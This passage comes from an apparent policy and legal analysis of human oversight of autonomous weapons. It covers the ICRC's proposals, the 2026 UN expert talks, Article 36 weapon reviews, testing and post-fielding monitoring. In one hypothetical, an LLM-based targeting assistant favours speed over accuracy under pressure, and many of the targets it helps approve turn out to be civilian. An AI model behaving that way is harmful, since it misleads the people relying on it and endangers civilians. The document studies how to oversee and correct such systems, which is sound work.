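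Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) calls on companies and states to stop providing AI for the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Stop Killer Robots is among the signatories, according to CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military*.

### Weapons that must react in seconds

Some defensive weapons have to fire before a person could step in. Close-in weapon systems shoot at missiles approaching a ship or base, and active protection systems on vehicles shoot at incoming rockets. At the UN talks, Singapore opposed a proposal that people should remain able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Its delegate said that in air defence a threat may arrive within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene meaningfully. Israel, in line with its earlier argument, also objected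 to wording that might imply continuous supervision.

The ICRC replies that armed forces have used both kinds of system for years with human supervisors who can cancel or suspend an attack, and that a human operator supervises almost all existing autonomous weapons in real time. Mines are the main exception. The operator of a ship's gun can't approve each burst, but she can watch the radar picture for minutes beforehand and switch off the automatic mode if an airliner comes near.

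Autonomous missile defence is also easier to justify because an incoming missile is a military objective by nature and no slower weapon would stop it. In the ICRC's view, an attacker may have to choose a weapon that allows human intervention if that is feasible and would reduce harm to civilians. This argument applies to someone who sends an autonomous drone after a parked lorry, but not to a crew with ten seconds before a missile hits them.

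Singapore's objection therefore succeeds against a rule that would let a person veto each shot, but the ICRC does not propose such a rule. Fast defences raise a harder problem for the ICRC's proposal to restrict use to places without civilians. An automatic gun that protects a city from rockets has to operate where civilians live, and the ICRC's list of restrictions contains no express exception for it, so treaty drafters would probably have to write one.

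### Weapons that lose their link

The other practical objection is that a duty to supervise would outlaw any weapon that an enemy can jam. The ICRC avoids this by asking for supervision and timely deactivation only "to the maximum extent feasible". A weapon that no one can supervise must be able to destroy or neutralise itself, and must stop functioning as an autonomous weapon once it no longer serves the purpose for which it was launched. Under that wording, a drone that lost contact could complete an otherwise lawful mission, but it couldn't keep searching for targets indefinitely.

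States have regulated unsupervised weapons in this way before. In 1907 they agreed rules on naval contact mines, including some that required mines to become harmless when the user lost control of them. A 1996 protocol on landmines required measures such as fencing and monitoring, and limited how long some mines could stay active. But in 1997 a large majority of states decided that such precautions were not enough for mines triggered by people, and banned them. This history supports the ICRC's fallback for weapons aimed at objects and its refusal to extend that fallback to weapons aimed at people.

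The word "feasible" still gives armies considerable discretion, though an attacker with two autonomous weapons available may have to choose the one that a person can stop. But where jamming defeats every link along a front, the attacker can't supervise either weapon. The only remaining safeguards are then the limits set in advance and the self-destruct mechanism, and the ICRC's position becomes a stricter version of the case for completing oversight before launch.

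The strike at Zaporizhzhia would have broken the proposed rules even if jamming had made an antenna useless. It hit a petrol station, which is not a military objective by nature, and civilians were there.

### The ethical argument

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object to them even if the weapons never broke the law. On 25 August 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line", Common Dreams reported. The ICRC had earlier warned that these weapons in effect replace human decisions about life and death with sensors, software and machine processes. The ICRC does not cover this concern in its legal paper, but says that states must address it in addition to the legal requirements.

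The legal case against weapons that target people depends on the risk that they will attack someone the law protects. That case would become weaker if engineers built a weapon that recognised surrender more reliably than frightened soldiers do. The ethical objection would not weaken, because it also covers enemy fighters whom a soldier could lawfully shoot. But it gives no reason to supervise an attack on a radar with nobody near it.

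One reply to the objection that machines should not decide to kill is that artillery crews have long killed people they never saw, and that victims are no better off because a human chose to kill them. Another is that if a machine killed fewer civilians, requiring a human decision would lead to more civilian deaths. Someone who accepts the objection can answer that the gunner at least decided to attack those people or that place, and that a person should have to make the decision to kill. Better test results would not settle this disagreement.

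## The case for spreading oversight over the whole life of a system

In the harvest case, the engineers knew that their test footage showed only desert roads, and the brigade knew that farmers were bringing in the crop, but nobody knew both. People who want to spread oversight over a system's whole life expect many failures to happen this way. People at each stage have knowledge or power that people at other stages lack, so careful work at one stage can't fully replace the work at another.

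Supporters of spreading oversight over a system's whole life agree with defenders of early oversight that people make many of the choices that decide an attack's outcome before launch, and with the ICRC that some duties continue after it. They also propose dividing the work of oversight, and they pay more attention to what an army learns from an attack afterwards.

### Developers, commanders and operators

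In Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, Lena Trabucco, who studies the law of military AI, describes human control as a series of judgements by developers, commanders and operators rather than a single act such as pressing a trigger.

Developers set the system's parameters, choose the machine-learning technique, compile and clean the training data, and design the operators' screen. If they train a system on unrepresentative data, it may repeatedly misidentify the same kind of civilian object. A badly designed screen can overload operators or push them towards one decision. Trabucco wants legal advisers involved from the beginning, because otherwise engineers in effect settle legal questions through technical choices.

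Commanders decide whether to use a system at all, and they can confine it to an area, a category of military objective or a period of time. Trabucco thinks these limits can matter more than a last-minute intervention, but a commander can set them well only if someone has told her how the system fails. She doesn't need to write code, just as she doesn't need to know the physics of a bullet. Trabucco also assigns commanders much of the work after fielding, such as training units, overseeing software updates and testing systems already in service.

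Operators guide a system by authorising updates or adjustments that keep it within the law and the commander's intent. They also observe its behaviour in real time and terminate engagements that risk breaking the law or going beyond the mission's limits.

Trabucco argues that operators have, in some ways, the least control of anyone involved. Before an operator starts work, other people have chosen the data, designed the screen, and decided where and for how long the system will operate. She may have little more than a stop button, which she must press at machine speed after hours of inactivity. If the screen doesn't show the software's uncertainty, her power to intervene may be mostly symbolic. Trabucco therefore wants governments to use the earlier stages to reduce the problems operators face.

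This is convincing as a claim about how many decisions an operator can influence, but it doesn't follow that her contribution matters least. Of the three, only she can respond to something that happens after launch, such as the family arriving on the island by rowing boat. Trabucco accepts this, and calls operators the final safeguard but not the only one.

### Learning from errors

Trabucco says little about how a lesson from one attack should reach the people planning the next. Kwik (2025) focuses on that problem in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a paper from the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague.

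In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, autonomous drones kill several civilians during a month-long operation. Patterns on the region's traditional clothing, seen from a particular angle, make the software misclassify the people wearing it. The army had tested the drones on typical local clothing but had not discovered the effect of that angle. Several platoons then have similar incidents. Kwik treats the initial failure as a genuine accident and criticizes what people do, or fail to do, during and after it. Once one platoon has seen the fault, the army can know about it and prevent some of the later deaths.

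A hypothetical example shows why reporting matters. Suppose twenty platoons each fly ten missions a week, and the fault causes a wrongful attack once in every 200 missions on average. A single platoon would see one about every twenty weeks and might dismiss it as bad luck. The twenty platoons together would see about one a week, or four in a month. If the army collected reports and grounded the drones within a few days of the first attack, it could expect to prevent more than half of the four.

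In Kwik's other case, officers use a chat program built on a large language model to analyse targets. Working under pressure, they phrase their questions urgently, and the model responds by favouring speed over accuracy. A month later, a non-governmental organisation reveals that many of the approved targets were civilian. Testers might have missed this problem even in a realistic exercise, because people who know they are in a simulation may write differently.

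The drone platoons had incidents to report, but the officers using the chat program apparently had no sign that anything was wrong, so a button for reporting errors would not have helped them. Someone would have had to investigate a sample of the strikes afterwards, using evidence that didn't come from the program.

Kwik proposes a method called Iterative Assessment, in which people report failures, analyse them and change what they do, then repeat the process as new evidence arrives. They use the results to review the system and to decide how to use it, including during an operation. Kwik assumes the army has already tested and reviewed the system in good faith, and offers the method as an addition to those duties.

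The paper presents Iterative Assessment as best practice rather than a binding obligation under existing law. Kwik adds that, on a more permissive reading of IHL, the method fits the duty in Article 57 to take constant care to spare civilians. The paper also argues that the spirit of IHL requires all feasible steps to prevent a repetition once a risk becomes knowable, which comes close to claiming that a duty exists.

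These positions are easier to reconcile if we separate using information from collecting it. A commander who has read the first platoon's report can't ignore it when she takes precautions in her next attack. It is less clear whether the law requires the army to collect the report and send it to her. Unless the army has a way to do this, she may act reasonably on the information she has and still repeat an error that another unit discovered a week earlier.

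### National policies

The United Kingdom's 2022 defence AI policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, allows more than one form of "context-appropriate human involvement". A person may supervise a weapon in real time or control it by setting its operating limits in advance. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, turns the policy into procedures for the whole life of a system and makes senior officers responsible for overseeing them.

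At the UN talks in the week of 31 August 2026, the British delegate warned that focusing too narrowly on responsibility at one point in the life cycle could miss forms of governance and control that support lawful conduct, according to the unofficial UN transcript.

Dozens of states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding statement that the United States launched in 2023. The declaration calls for testing and assurance across a system's life cycle. For systems that continuously learn or update themselves, it calls on states to use processes such as monitoring to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded.

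Self-learning systems are obvious candidates for monitoring because the version in use may differ from the version that passed the tests. But the program in the harvest case failed without having changed, so an army that monitored only its self-learning systems would have missed the failure. That army might still have caught it by following the declaration's broader provision on testing across the life cycle.

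### When each stage relies on the others

Dividing oversight among many people creates a risk that each will rely on someone else to catch a problem. In the harvest case, the engineers might have assumed that the lawyers would restrict the program to deserts. The lawyers might have expected the commander to check local conditions, while she took their approval to mean that the program would work anywhere. These assumptions were all plausible, but nobody compared the farmland with the test footage.

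The effect can be large enough to cancel the benefit of extra checks. If three people independently check a system and each catches 80 per cent of dangerous faults, only 8 in 1,000 get past all three. If each becomes less careful because the others are there, and catches only 40 per cent, 216 get through, which is more than the 200 that one careful person working alone would miss.

The independence of the checks matters as well as the effort put into them. If the engineers, the lawyers and the commander all rely on the same test report, an omission from that report may mislead all three. An observer with her own source of information may add more protection than another person signing off on the same report.

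Trabucco recognises the danger of assuming that human control exists when it may not. She argues that states must therefore specify who exercises judgement, where and when. In the harvest case, the engineers would be responsible for telling commanders what the footage contained, and the officer who switches the program on would have to compare that footage with the conditions in front of her. States would also have to name someone with the power to withdraw the program when units report errors.

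Assigning oversight tasks to each stage does more to prevent forgotten tasks than to settle disagreements about how far work at one stage can reduce the need for oversight at another. An army could assign every task clearly and still decide that good testing makes supervision unnecessary. Its policy could be called "oversight throughout the life cycle" even though it would be close to completing oversight before launch. One of the main disputes in the UN negotiations was whether states may replace supervision with testing in this way.

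Dividing the work also complicates blame, as Trabucco suggests in remarking that no single actor bears all responsibility. But a state answers for the conduct of its armed forces as a whole, so it can't escape responsibility by showing that each office relied on another. It may be harder, though, to find one person whose mistake was serious enough to justify punishment.

### What the UN experts agreed

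The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Between 2024 and 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) held 30 days of formal meetings. Its task was to draft elements of a possible instrument by consensus, without deciding whether it would be binding.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, in its draft of 18 December 2025, covered much of a system's life. Under this draft, states were to ensure that the people responsible could anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. A weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, even through learning in real time. States were also to ensure that they could deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it could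 destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The "and/or" allowed a weapon that could destroy itself but that an operator had no way to stop.

A separate part of the draft called for context-appropriate human judgement and control "across the lifecycle" and covered realistic simulations, training, and measures against biased data and automation bias. Another clause required states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that might involve violations of IHL. The kind of learning that Kwik describes would have to start with these mechanisms.

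Most of these measures used the word "should". In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots asked the group to make the life-cycle measures mandatory and to delete a phrase that distinguished them from states' legal obligations.

In the final week, the chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, proposed that people could exercise control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine" that the weapon's use would comply with IHL. Norway's delegate objected that this wording could imply a decision before activation is always enough, although the duty of constant care requires people to reassess as circumstances change. Pakistan feared that the decision could replace control. A commander might satisfy the clause by deciding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if she had no way to constrain what the weapon did next.

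Israel objected for nearly the opposite reason. It said the words could be read as requiring a human determination for each use, and it did not accept that IHL requires this. It also asked to add "measures implemented prior to use" to the factors that states should consider.

States disagreed similarly about the list of control measures. The ICRC, Egypt and Pakistan opposed letting states pick from the list, and the ICRC said that every autonomous weapon needs all of the measures, though the details may vary. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. Israel wanted the text to say that measures "can include, where appropriate" those on the list. Norway praised the chair's wording because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional, which helps explain how states with opposed views could accept it.

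On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft. He had removed a paragraph against making, acquiring or transferring weapons that can't comply with IHL. Some form of that paragraph had been in the text since December. According to another United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but were still willing to work with the text. Switzerland called the draft a "possible landing zone" and warned against diluting it further.

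The group officially adopted its report on 4 September, after the chair proposed stopping the clock so that delegates could finish. According to Human Rights Watch, the actual time was the early hours of 5 September.

The UN's disarmament office lists the final report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026). We could not obtain the report's text, so we could not compare it line by line with the December draft. The table relies instead on statements by the chair, delegates and campaigners. Where the table describes a clause as surviving, the exact wording is uncertain.

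| December 2025 draft | Reported outcome by adoption | Who sought the change |
|---|---|---|
| "Human judgement and control" is needed | The order became "control and human judgment" | Israel and the UK supported it; Norway and Pakistan preferred the old order |
| States refrain from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that can't comply with IHL | The chair deleted this on 3 September | Some delegations had rejected "shall" |
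| The rules apply to design and development as well as use | The final text has no references to design and development | Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text |
| Users give due regard to ethical considerations | The final text omits ethics | Israel had proposed cutting the clause |
| Human judgement and control ensure compliance with international law, in particular IHL | The scope is narrower, but accounts differ on how much | Israel preferred IHL alone; the United States proposed the law applicable in armed conflict |
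| Users limit targets, duration, area and number of engagements | The number of engagements was missing from a proposal in the last week; its final fate is unclear | Unclear; Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted it back |
| The weapon can't significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention | A related clause apparently survived | Israel wanted to bar only changes that would violate IHL |
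| States can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can disable itself | No account reports its removal | None reported |
| States ensure judgement and control across the life cycle | Measures for various stages survive; the fate of this clause is unclear | None identified |
| States "should" conduct legal reviews | The near-final text apparently said "must" | None identified |

Human Rights Watch says the final text refers only to IHL, but the chair's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* uses the phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict". That phrase is close to the American proposal and could include some human rights law as well as IHL.

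Human Rights Watch also regrets the loss of references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Those words were not in the December draft, so states must have added them to a later draft during 2026 before they were removed.

The December draft asked states to ensure that commanders and operators understood a weapon's capabilities and limits. By 3 September, the chair had replaced this with a requirement that people be able to understand them, explaining that understanding itself is hard to guarantee. An army could meet the new standard by issuing a clear manual, even if nobody read it. This change significantly weakens a system of oversight in which each person depends on information from the others.

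The apparent change to "must" for legal reviews goes in the other direction. It comes from the reservations Turkey read out shortly before adoption. The chair also shortened a paragraph on accountability to avoid interfering in states' internal matters. That was probably the December clause on investigating incidents, though he didn't identify it in his explanation.

It isn't entirely clear who diluted the text, either. Austria blamed late changes by "a few delegations" without naming them. The head of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to The Express Tribune (2026). The transcripts show that Israel asked for several of the changes, but much of the bargaining over human control took place in informal meetings.

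### The Review Conference

The experts recommended that the convention's parties endorse the elements at their Seventh Review Conference in November 2026 and decide how to continue. By September, 76 states, including 70 parties to the convention, supported moving to negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch. Those 70 were a majority of the parties, but they make decisions by consensus.

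Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, says about 100 countries supported binding rules within a relatively short time. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

After a week of talks, the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible instrument by 2028, the Associated Press reports in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Anews reports that the experts will develop it over two years and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate one, and pointed out that in a UN General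 Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations. Any of the convention's 128 parties can still block a binding protocol.

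## What a legal review of a weapon decides, and when it must be repeated

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires the treaty's parties to review autonomous weapons before fielding them, whether or not a new protocol emerges by 2028. Defenders of early oversight rely heavily on this review, so it matters what reviewers decide and how long their decision remains valid.

### From the first study to the conditions of use

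The duty to review a weapon covers its study, development, acquisition and adoption. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, explains that reviewers can look lightly at an idea under study but usually have to look harder once development starts. The last check before fielding can be short if the earlier ones went well. A state that buys a weapon abroad must conduct its own review even if the seller has already done one, partly because manufacturers may overstate a weapon's accuracy.

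British military lawyers conduct reviews at three points, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016): when the ministry commits money to developing a capability, when it commits to buying particular equipment, and when the finished equipment enters service. If battlefield events create an urgent need, the lawyers can give their advice orally and write it up later.

Reviewers then need evidence. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), compiled for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, collects nine states' accounts of their review procedures. German reviewers normally receive a complete technical description of the weapon, including its intended use, actual effects, reliability, and any risks that remain when soldiers use it as intended. Belgian reviewers may run their own tests or use another state's results. British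 lawyers footnote the documents they relied on, and the procurement team checks that the lawyers have understood the technology.

With AI, much of this evidence belongs to the company that built the system. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) warns that contracts and proprietary claims can make it hard to share. Buchan points out that even an excellent record of telling combatants from civilians may be due more to luck than to judgement if nobody can explain it technically. In the harvest case, the lawyers would have learned about the missing tractors only if they had thought to ask what else was on the roads where the army might fight.

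Reviewers first confirm that Article 36 applies, then check whether a specific rule bans or restricts the weapon, as one does for blinding lasers. If none does, they turn to the general rules. US lawyers ask whether the weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it falls into a prohibited category, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. Reviewers judge the weapon's normal or expected use and don't have to foresee every possible misuse.

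Autonomy makes the general rules harder to apply. A rifle doesn't distinguish soldiers from civilians, so its reviewers can leave that task to the person firing it. If software does part of the task, reviewers have to assess whether it performs well enough for its users to comply with the law. No treaty specifies how well such software must perform, and lawyers disagree about whether a machine should match a trained soldier or do better.

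Reviewers rarely give a plain yes or no. In Germany, they can decide on legal grounds alone in only a few cases, such as when a weapon falls under an absolute ban. The Dutch authorities told Boulanin and Verbruggen that very few weapons had passed without conditions or restrictions. The armed forces put these conditions and restrictions into operating instructions or binding directives.

Buchan imagines an uncrewed vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed over rough ground in bad weather. A reviewer could approve it and give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which they may send it out. For AI systems that engineers can't adequately explain or predict, he suggests stricter conditions. A state might have to use them only for defence, only in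 stable and predictable environments, or only under direct human control.

That last condition makes approval depend on supervision. If reviewers approve a drone only on the understanding that an operator will watch it, the army can't cite their approval as a reason to do without the operator.

### An approved weapon in an unlawful attack

Suppose reviewers approve a guided missile that landed within two metres of its aim point in nearly every trial. Years later, a commander fires one at a hotel where enemy troops were staying the day before. She could easily ask a nearby observer whether they are still there, but she doesn't. The troops left overnight, and displaced families have since moved in. The missile performs as it did in the trials, but the commander has failed to take a feasible step to verify her target.

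The reviewers made no mistake. They knew how accurate the missile was, but could not have known anything about the guests at a particular hotel. The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006) quotes the organisation's commentary on the Protocol to make the general point that when people use a precise weapon abusively against civilians, the law prohibits that use, not the weapon.

Reviewers can still warn commanders about foreseeable risks. Buchan discusses software called Where's Daddy?, which Israel reportedly used in Gaza to track suspected fighters to their homes. Because attacking people at home obviously endangers their families and neighbours, he thinks a review should require commanders to assess the likely civilian harm carefully before each strike, and to consider waiting or using a less destructive munition. Someone would still have to find out who was in the house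 at the time of each strike.

Legal approval of a weapon therefore does not settle whether the attacks made with it are lawful. This is consistent with the case for completing oversight before launch, because its defenders also count the commander's decision about where and when to attack as part of that oversight.

### Gaps in the system of reviews

More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, but fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons, according to a 2019 count that Buchan cites. That is fewer than one party in eight, even if all of those countries are parties. Some states may review weapons without telling anyone, and many buy few weapons, but the figure is still low for a treaty obligation from 1977.

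States outside the Protocol may not be legally required to review weapons. The United States set up a formal review mechanism in 1974, before the Protocol existed, but it conducts reviews as a matter of policy and has said that it doesn't regard Article 36 as customary law. Israel calls legal reviews the best way for a state to make sure it uses only lawful weapons, but doesn't call them a customary obligation.

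The ICRC says the duty to review weapons arguably binds every state, because states may not use unlawful weapons and so must find out which weapons are unlawful. Buchan derives a narrower duty from the obligation to "respect and to ensure respect" for IHL, which appears in the Geneva Conventions and is also customary law. In his view, states must review a weapon before fielding it, but not during study and development, and only against IHL. Article 36 requires reviews at those earlier stages too, and against all the international law that applies to the state.

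Buchan's reading would require the United States and Israel to do some kind of review before fielding an AI weapon, whatever they think of Article 36. The argument is plausible, but it gives little guidance on how thorough the review must be or when they would have to repeat it.

Outsiders can seldom check how carefully a state reviews its weapons. Britain says its reviews inherently involve classified material. Belgium doesn't classify its reviews but restricts access to people who need to know. States have good reasons not to publish a weapon's weaknesses, but secrecy also means that other governments can't tell whether a state reviewed an AI system carefully or just accepted the manufacturer's claims. States could describe their methods without revealing results, and some have begun to. Fourteen states attended a British forum on weapons reviews in 2015.

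Lawyers also disagree about which software needs a review. Article 36 covers "means" of warfare as well as weapons, and Buchan uses a common definition of a means as equipment that isn't itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Navigation software would fall outside this definition. He would include Lavender and Gospel, which Israel used in Gaza to propose people and buildings as targets, according to press reports. He thinks they qualify even though people made the final decisions.

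British policy likewise requires lawyers to review software that processes target data. But the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so a program like Maven would need a review there only if lawyers treated it as an integral part of a weapon. If they didn't, the targeter clicking "accept" could be using software that no weapons reviewer had examined.

The Lieber Institute analysis recommends focusing less on these labels and more on what a piece of software does and whether international law regulates that function. This approach suits language models particularly well, because an officer might use the same model to summarise a logistics report and to rank targets, and only the second use raises questions of distinction. A review of the model as a product would have difficulty separating the two uses.

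### When a changed weapon counts as new

Article 36 requires a legal review of "new" weapons, but engineers can change a fielded AI system at any time with a software update. According to the ICRC's guide, the duty also covers an existing weapon if a modification alters its function, and a weapon modified after passing a review. A state may have to repeat a review even if the weapon hasn't changed, for instance because the state has joined a treaty that affects the weapon's legality.

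States whose procedures are public describe the threshold differently. The table draws on Boulanin and Verbruggen, the UK Ministry of Defence, Buchan and the Lieber Institute, and an account of Belgian practice on the ICRC's law and policy blog.

| State | What can lead to another review |
|---|---|
| Belgium | A modification that alters the weapon's function, or new information that might affect the legal advice |
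| Netherlands | A request, the reviewers' own initiative, or a date they set when they approved the weapon |
| United Kingdom | Any change in a system's use or capability |
| United States (Army) | A modification that substantially changes the intended use or anticipated effects |
| Australia | For autonomous weapons, reviews are to continue during service |

In the harvest case, moving the program from desert roads to farmland might count as a change in use under the British wording. It probably wouldn't count under the American wording, because nobody had modified anything. The Belgian rule would apply once somebody reported the tractors.

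Buchan thinks a state must repeat its review only after a material change, and he rejects the view that Article 36 requires continuous review throughout a weapon's life. In the easy cases, making an AI-enabled drone smaller and lighter to save fuel doesn't require another review, but enabling software that defends a state's own computer networks to pursue attackers into the attackers' networks does. Pump Court Chambers, a set of English barristers, advises arms manufacturers that an update to how a system selects targets can make it legally new, but concedes that nobody has settled where the threshold lies.

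Lawyers and engineers at a May 2025 symposium discussed a harder case, which the Lieber Institute describes. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and a force's autonomous weapons stop recognising the tanks. The force wants to update the recognition software within hours, if possible, before the enemy tries something else. The question is whether the updated weapon needs a new review.

One could argue that the weapon doesn't need another review, because it was approved to attack tanks and will still attack tanks. On this view, engineers are restoring a function that the enemy had disrupted.

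But retraining may also change which other objects the software mistakes for tanks. Farmers use old tyres to hold down the plastic sheets over their silage, and move the tyres on trailers. Suppose the old model ignored these trailers, but the new one has learned from a few hundred hurriedly collected images that a large object covered in tyres is probably a tank. The old model's mistake let enemy tanks escape, whereas the new one could lead the weapon to kill a farmer. The update would then have changed the weapon's effects without changing its intended use.

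Nobody can tell from the purpose of the update whether this has happened. The force would have to test the new model on civilian objects that carry tyres before its lawyers could sensibly decide whether to reopen the review. The test might take only an afternoon if engineers already had the images, but considerably longer if they had to collect them.

In the Lieber Institute post, two US Army lawyers think the Army's central office for weapons reviews can't keep pace with battlefield innovation. They suggest that legal advisers in units could conduct preliminary reviews, or that headquarters could approve a basic system and let lawyers in the theatre of war review later modifications. They also propose a faster central board that could use AI to screen and prioritise cases. They ask when retraining should require a new review, but don't propose a threshold.

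Moving the decision closer to the front would save time, but it might separate the lawyers from the people who understand the software. Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers will always have the technical knowledge to review AI in the field, or be able to reach experts who do. A brigade's lawyer could make a reasonable decision about the tyre update if it came with test results for farm trailers. Without those results, she would have to rely mostly on the engineers' confidence.

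Waiting can also be dangerous, since soldiers may die if their weapons can't find the tanks attacking them. But while the force tests the update, it may be able to use weapons that an operator aims, or have a person confirm each target that the new model proposes.

### Weapons that learn in service

A weapon that keeps learning in the field can change without anyone updating it. To approve such a weapon permanently, a reviewer would have to predict everything it might encounter, everything it might learn as a result, and whether all of that would be lawful. This is probably impossible unless the weapon can learn very little. Many lawyers therefore suggest repeating the review at intervals while the weapon is in service.

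The objection to reviewing a weapon after its behaviour has changed is that Article 36 is supposed to prevent the use of unlawful weapons. If a drone learns a new way of choosing targets on Monday and reviewers examine it on Friday, it may have attacked people in the days between in a way that nobody had assessed.

Field reviews can answer this objection only if each one covers both what the weapon does now and everything it might reasonably learn before the next review. Suppose reviewers can vouch for a drone's behaviour through one more week of learning, but no longer. The army would have to review it again within the week or stop it from learning when the week was up. If reviewers can't vouch for even a day of learning, the drone shouldn't learn in service.

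Engineers therefore have to restrict what the weapon can learn, and some kinds of learning are riskier than others. A drone that learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving vehicle has become better at something its reviewers already approved. If it also learns that it destroys more vehicles by attacking them in crowded streets, the risk to civilians increases, and people need to review that change before the drone acts on it. The UN experts' December draft made a somewhat similar distinction in its clause on weapons that change their own mission parameters.

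The argument is sound, but its central condition is difficult to meet. Engineers can impose a fixed limit that learning cannot change, such as a minimum distance from buildings, but limiting what an image classifier might learn to classify as a tank is much harder. Five hundred drones that learn separately could also become five hundred slightly different weapons, and reviewers would have to find a way to examine them all during a war.

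### New models within 30 days

An army whose models don't learn in service can still change them quickly by replacing them. The Department of War (2026), as the US Defense Department now calls itself, set out its AI strategy in a memo on 9 January. In it, Hegseth ordered officials to arrange with vendors to have the latest AI models in use within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for future model purchases.

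The 30-day target applies to AI models in general, not specifically to targeting software. Most of the department's three million personnel will use these models for work unrelated to attacks. But one of the strategy's leading projects will develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". If that project's tools run on commercial models, the target could bring a different model into the targeting process every few months.

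Hegseth also listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate when they inhibit rapid fielding. He told officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A new board that meets monthly can waive requirements that aren't set by statute.

The memo doesn't mention weapons reviews, and nothing in it suggests that Hegseth had them in mind. The board might have the power to waive a requirement to repeat one, since the department conducts these reviews under its own policies, but a waiver wouldn't release anyone from the law of war.

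It is hard to say whether a review fits into 30 days, because states don't publish how long their reviews take. The British ministry describes normal procurement as slow, with lawyers in constant contact with the procurement team, but its urgent reviews can be oral. Under Hegseth's September memo on counter-drone weapons, lawyers have 10 days to complete a review once they receive the necessary information. If the same limit applied to a new model in a targeting tool, engineers would have at most 20 of the 30 days to integrate the model, test it and write up the results.

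The lawyers could probably work that fast. The testing is more likely to suffer, particularly if officials regard it as an obstacle. A department that took the 30-day target seriously for targeting tools would need to prepare its tests before each model came out and be willing to keep the old model if the new one failed.

### Tracking performance after fielding

A requirement to repeat a review after a change is useful only if somebody notices the change. A software update is easy to notice because somebody has to send it. The harvest case involved no update, so the army would have had to count the program's errors to discover that anything was wrong.

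No general rule of IHL expressly requires a state to keep checking a weapon after it enters service. Article 36 mentions study, development, acquisition and adoption, but not service. Some national procedures go further. Germany keeps a project team in place for a product's entire life, and Belgium must reconsider its legal advice if new information appears. But the Belgian rule, as Boulanin and Verbruggen describe it, doesn't require anyone to look for that information.

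In a 2019 post on the ICRC's blog, which doesn't represent the organisation's official position, a legal scholar listed 16 things that reviewers of military AI might consider. These include whether people can monitor the software while it is in use, and whether they can set thresholds for switching it off or reviewing it again. The scholar was careful not to claim that international law already requires any of this.

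The general duty to ensure respect for IHL could be read to include a duty to track how weapons perform, because a state that never counts its weapons' mistakes is doing little to ensure that its forces respect the law. This argument seems right for a state that has reason to suspect a fault. It is less clear that the general duty requires every state to set up a monitoring system for every weapon, and few states appear to have said that it does. The duties that apply during attacks may provide a firmer basis for a duty to track performance.

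Civilian law is more explicit. Under Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, once the rules for high-risk systems apply, the provider of a program that ranks job applicants will have to collect and analyse data on the program's performance throughout its lifetime, even if the program is never modified. The provider will have to use the data to check that the program still complies with the Act, and will have to report serious incidents to the authorities.

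The Act excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. According to its preamble, public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force, but that framework has no express equivalent of Article 72. An army whose software mistakes tractors for military trucks will therefore not have to track those errors under the Act, as a company would if its software wrongly rejected job applicants.

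## What testing can show about a targeting system

Lawyers who review a weapon depend on test results, and commanders rely on the lawyers' approval. For testing to replace supervision after deployment, its results have to support conclusions about future attacks in places the testers may never have seen.

### Developmental and operational tests

In developmental testing, engineers and government test teams check whether a system still in development meets its specifications, and look for the ways it fails. In operational testing, soldiers like those who will use the system try it under realistic conditions. For a program that recognises vehicles, a developmental test might involve running it on thousands of labelled images and counting the errors. An operational test might have analysts use it for a twelve-hour shift, with a poor data link and a commander asking for targets.

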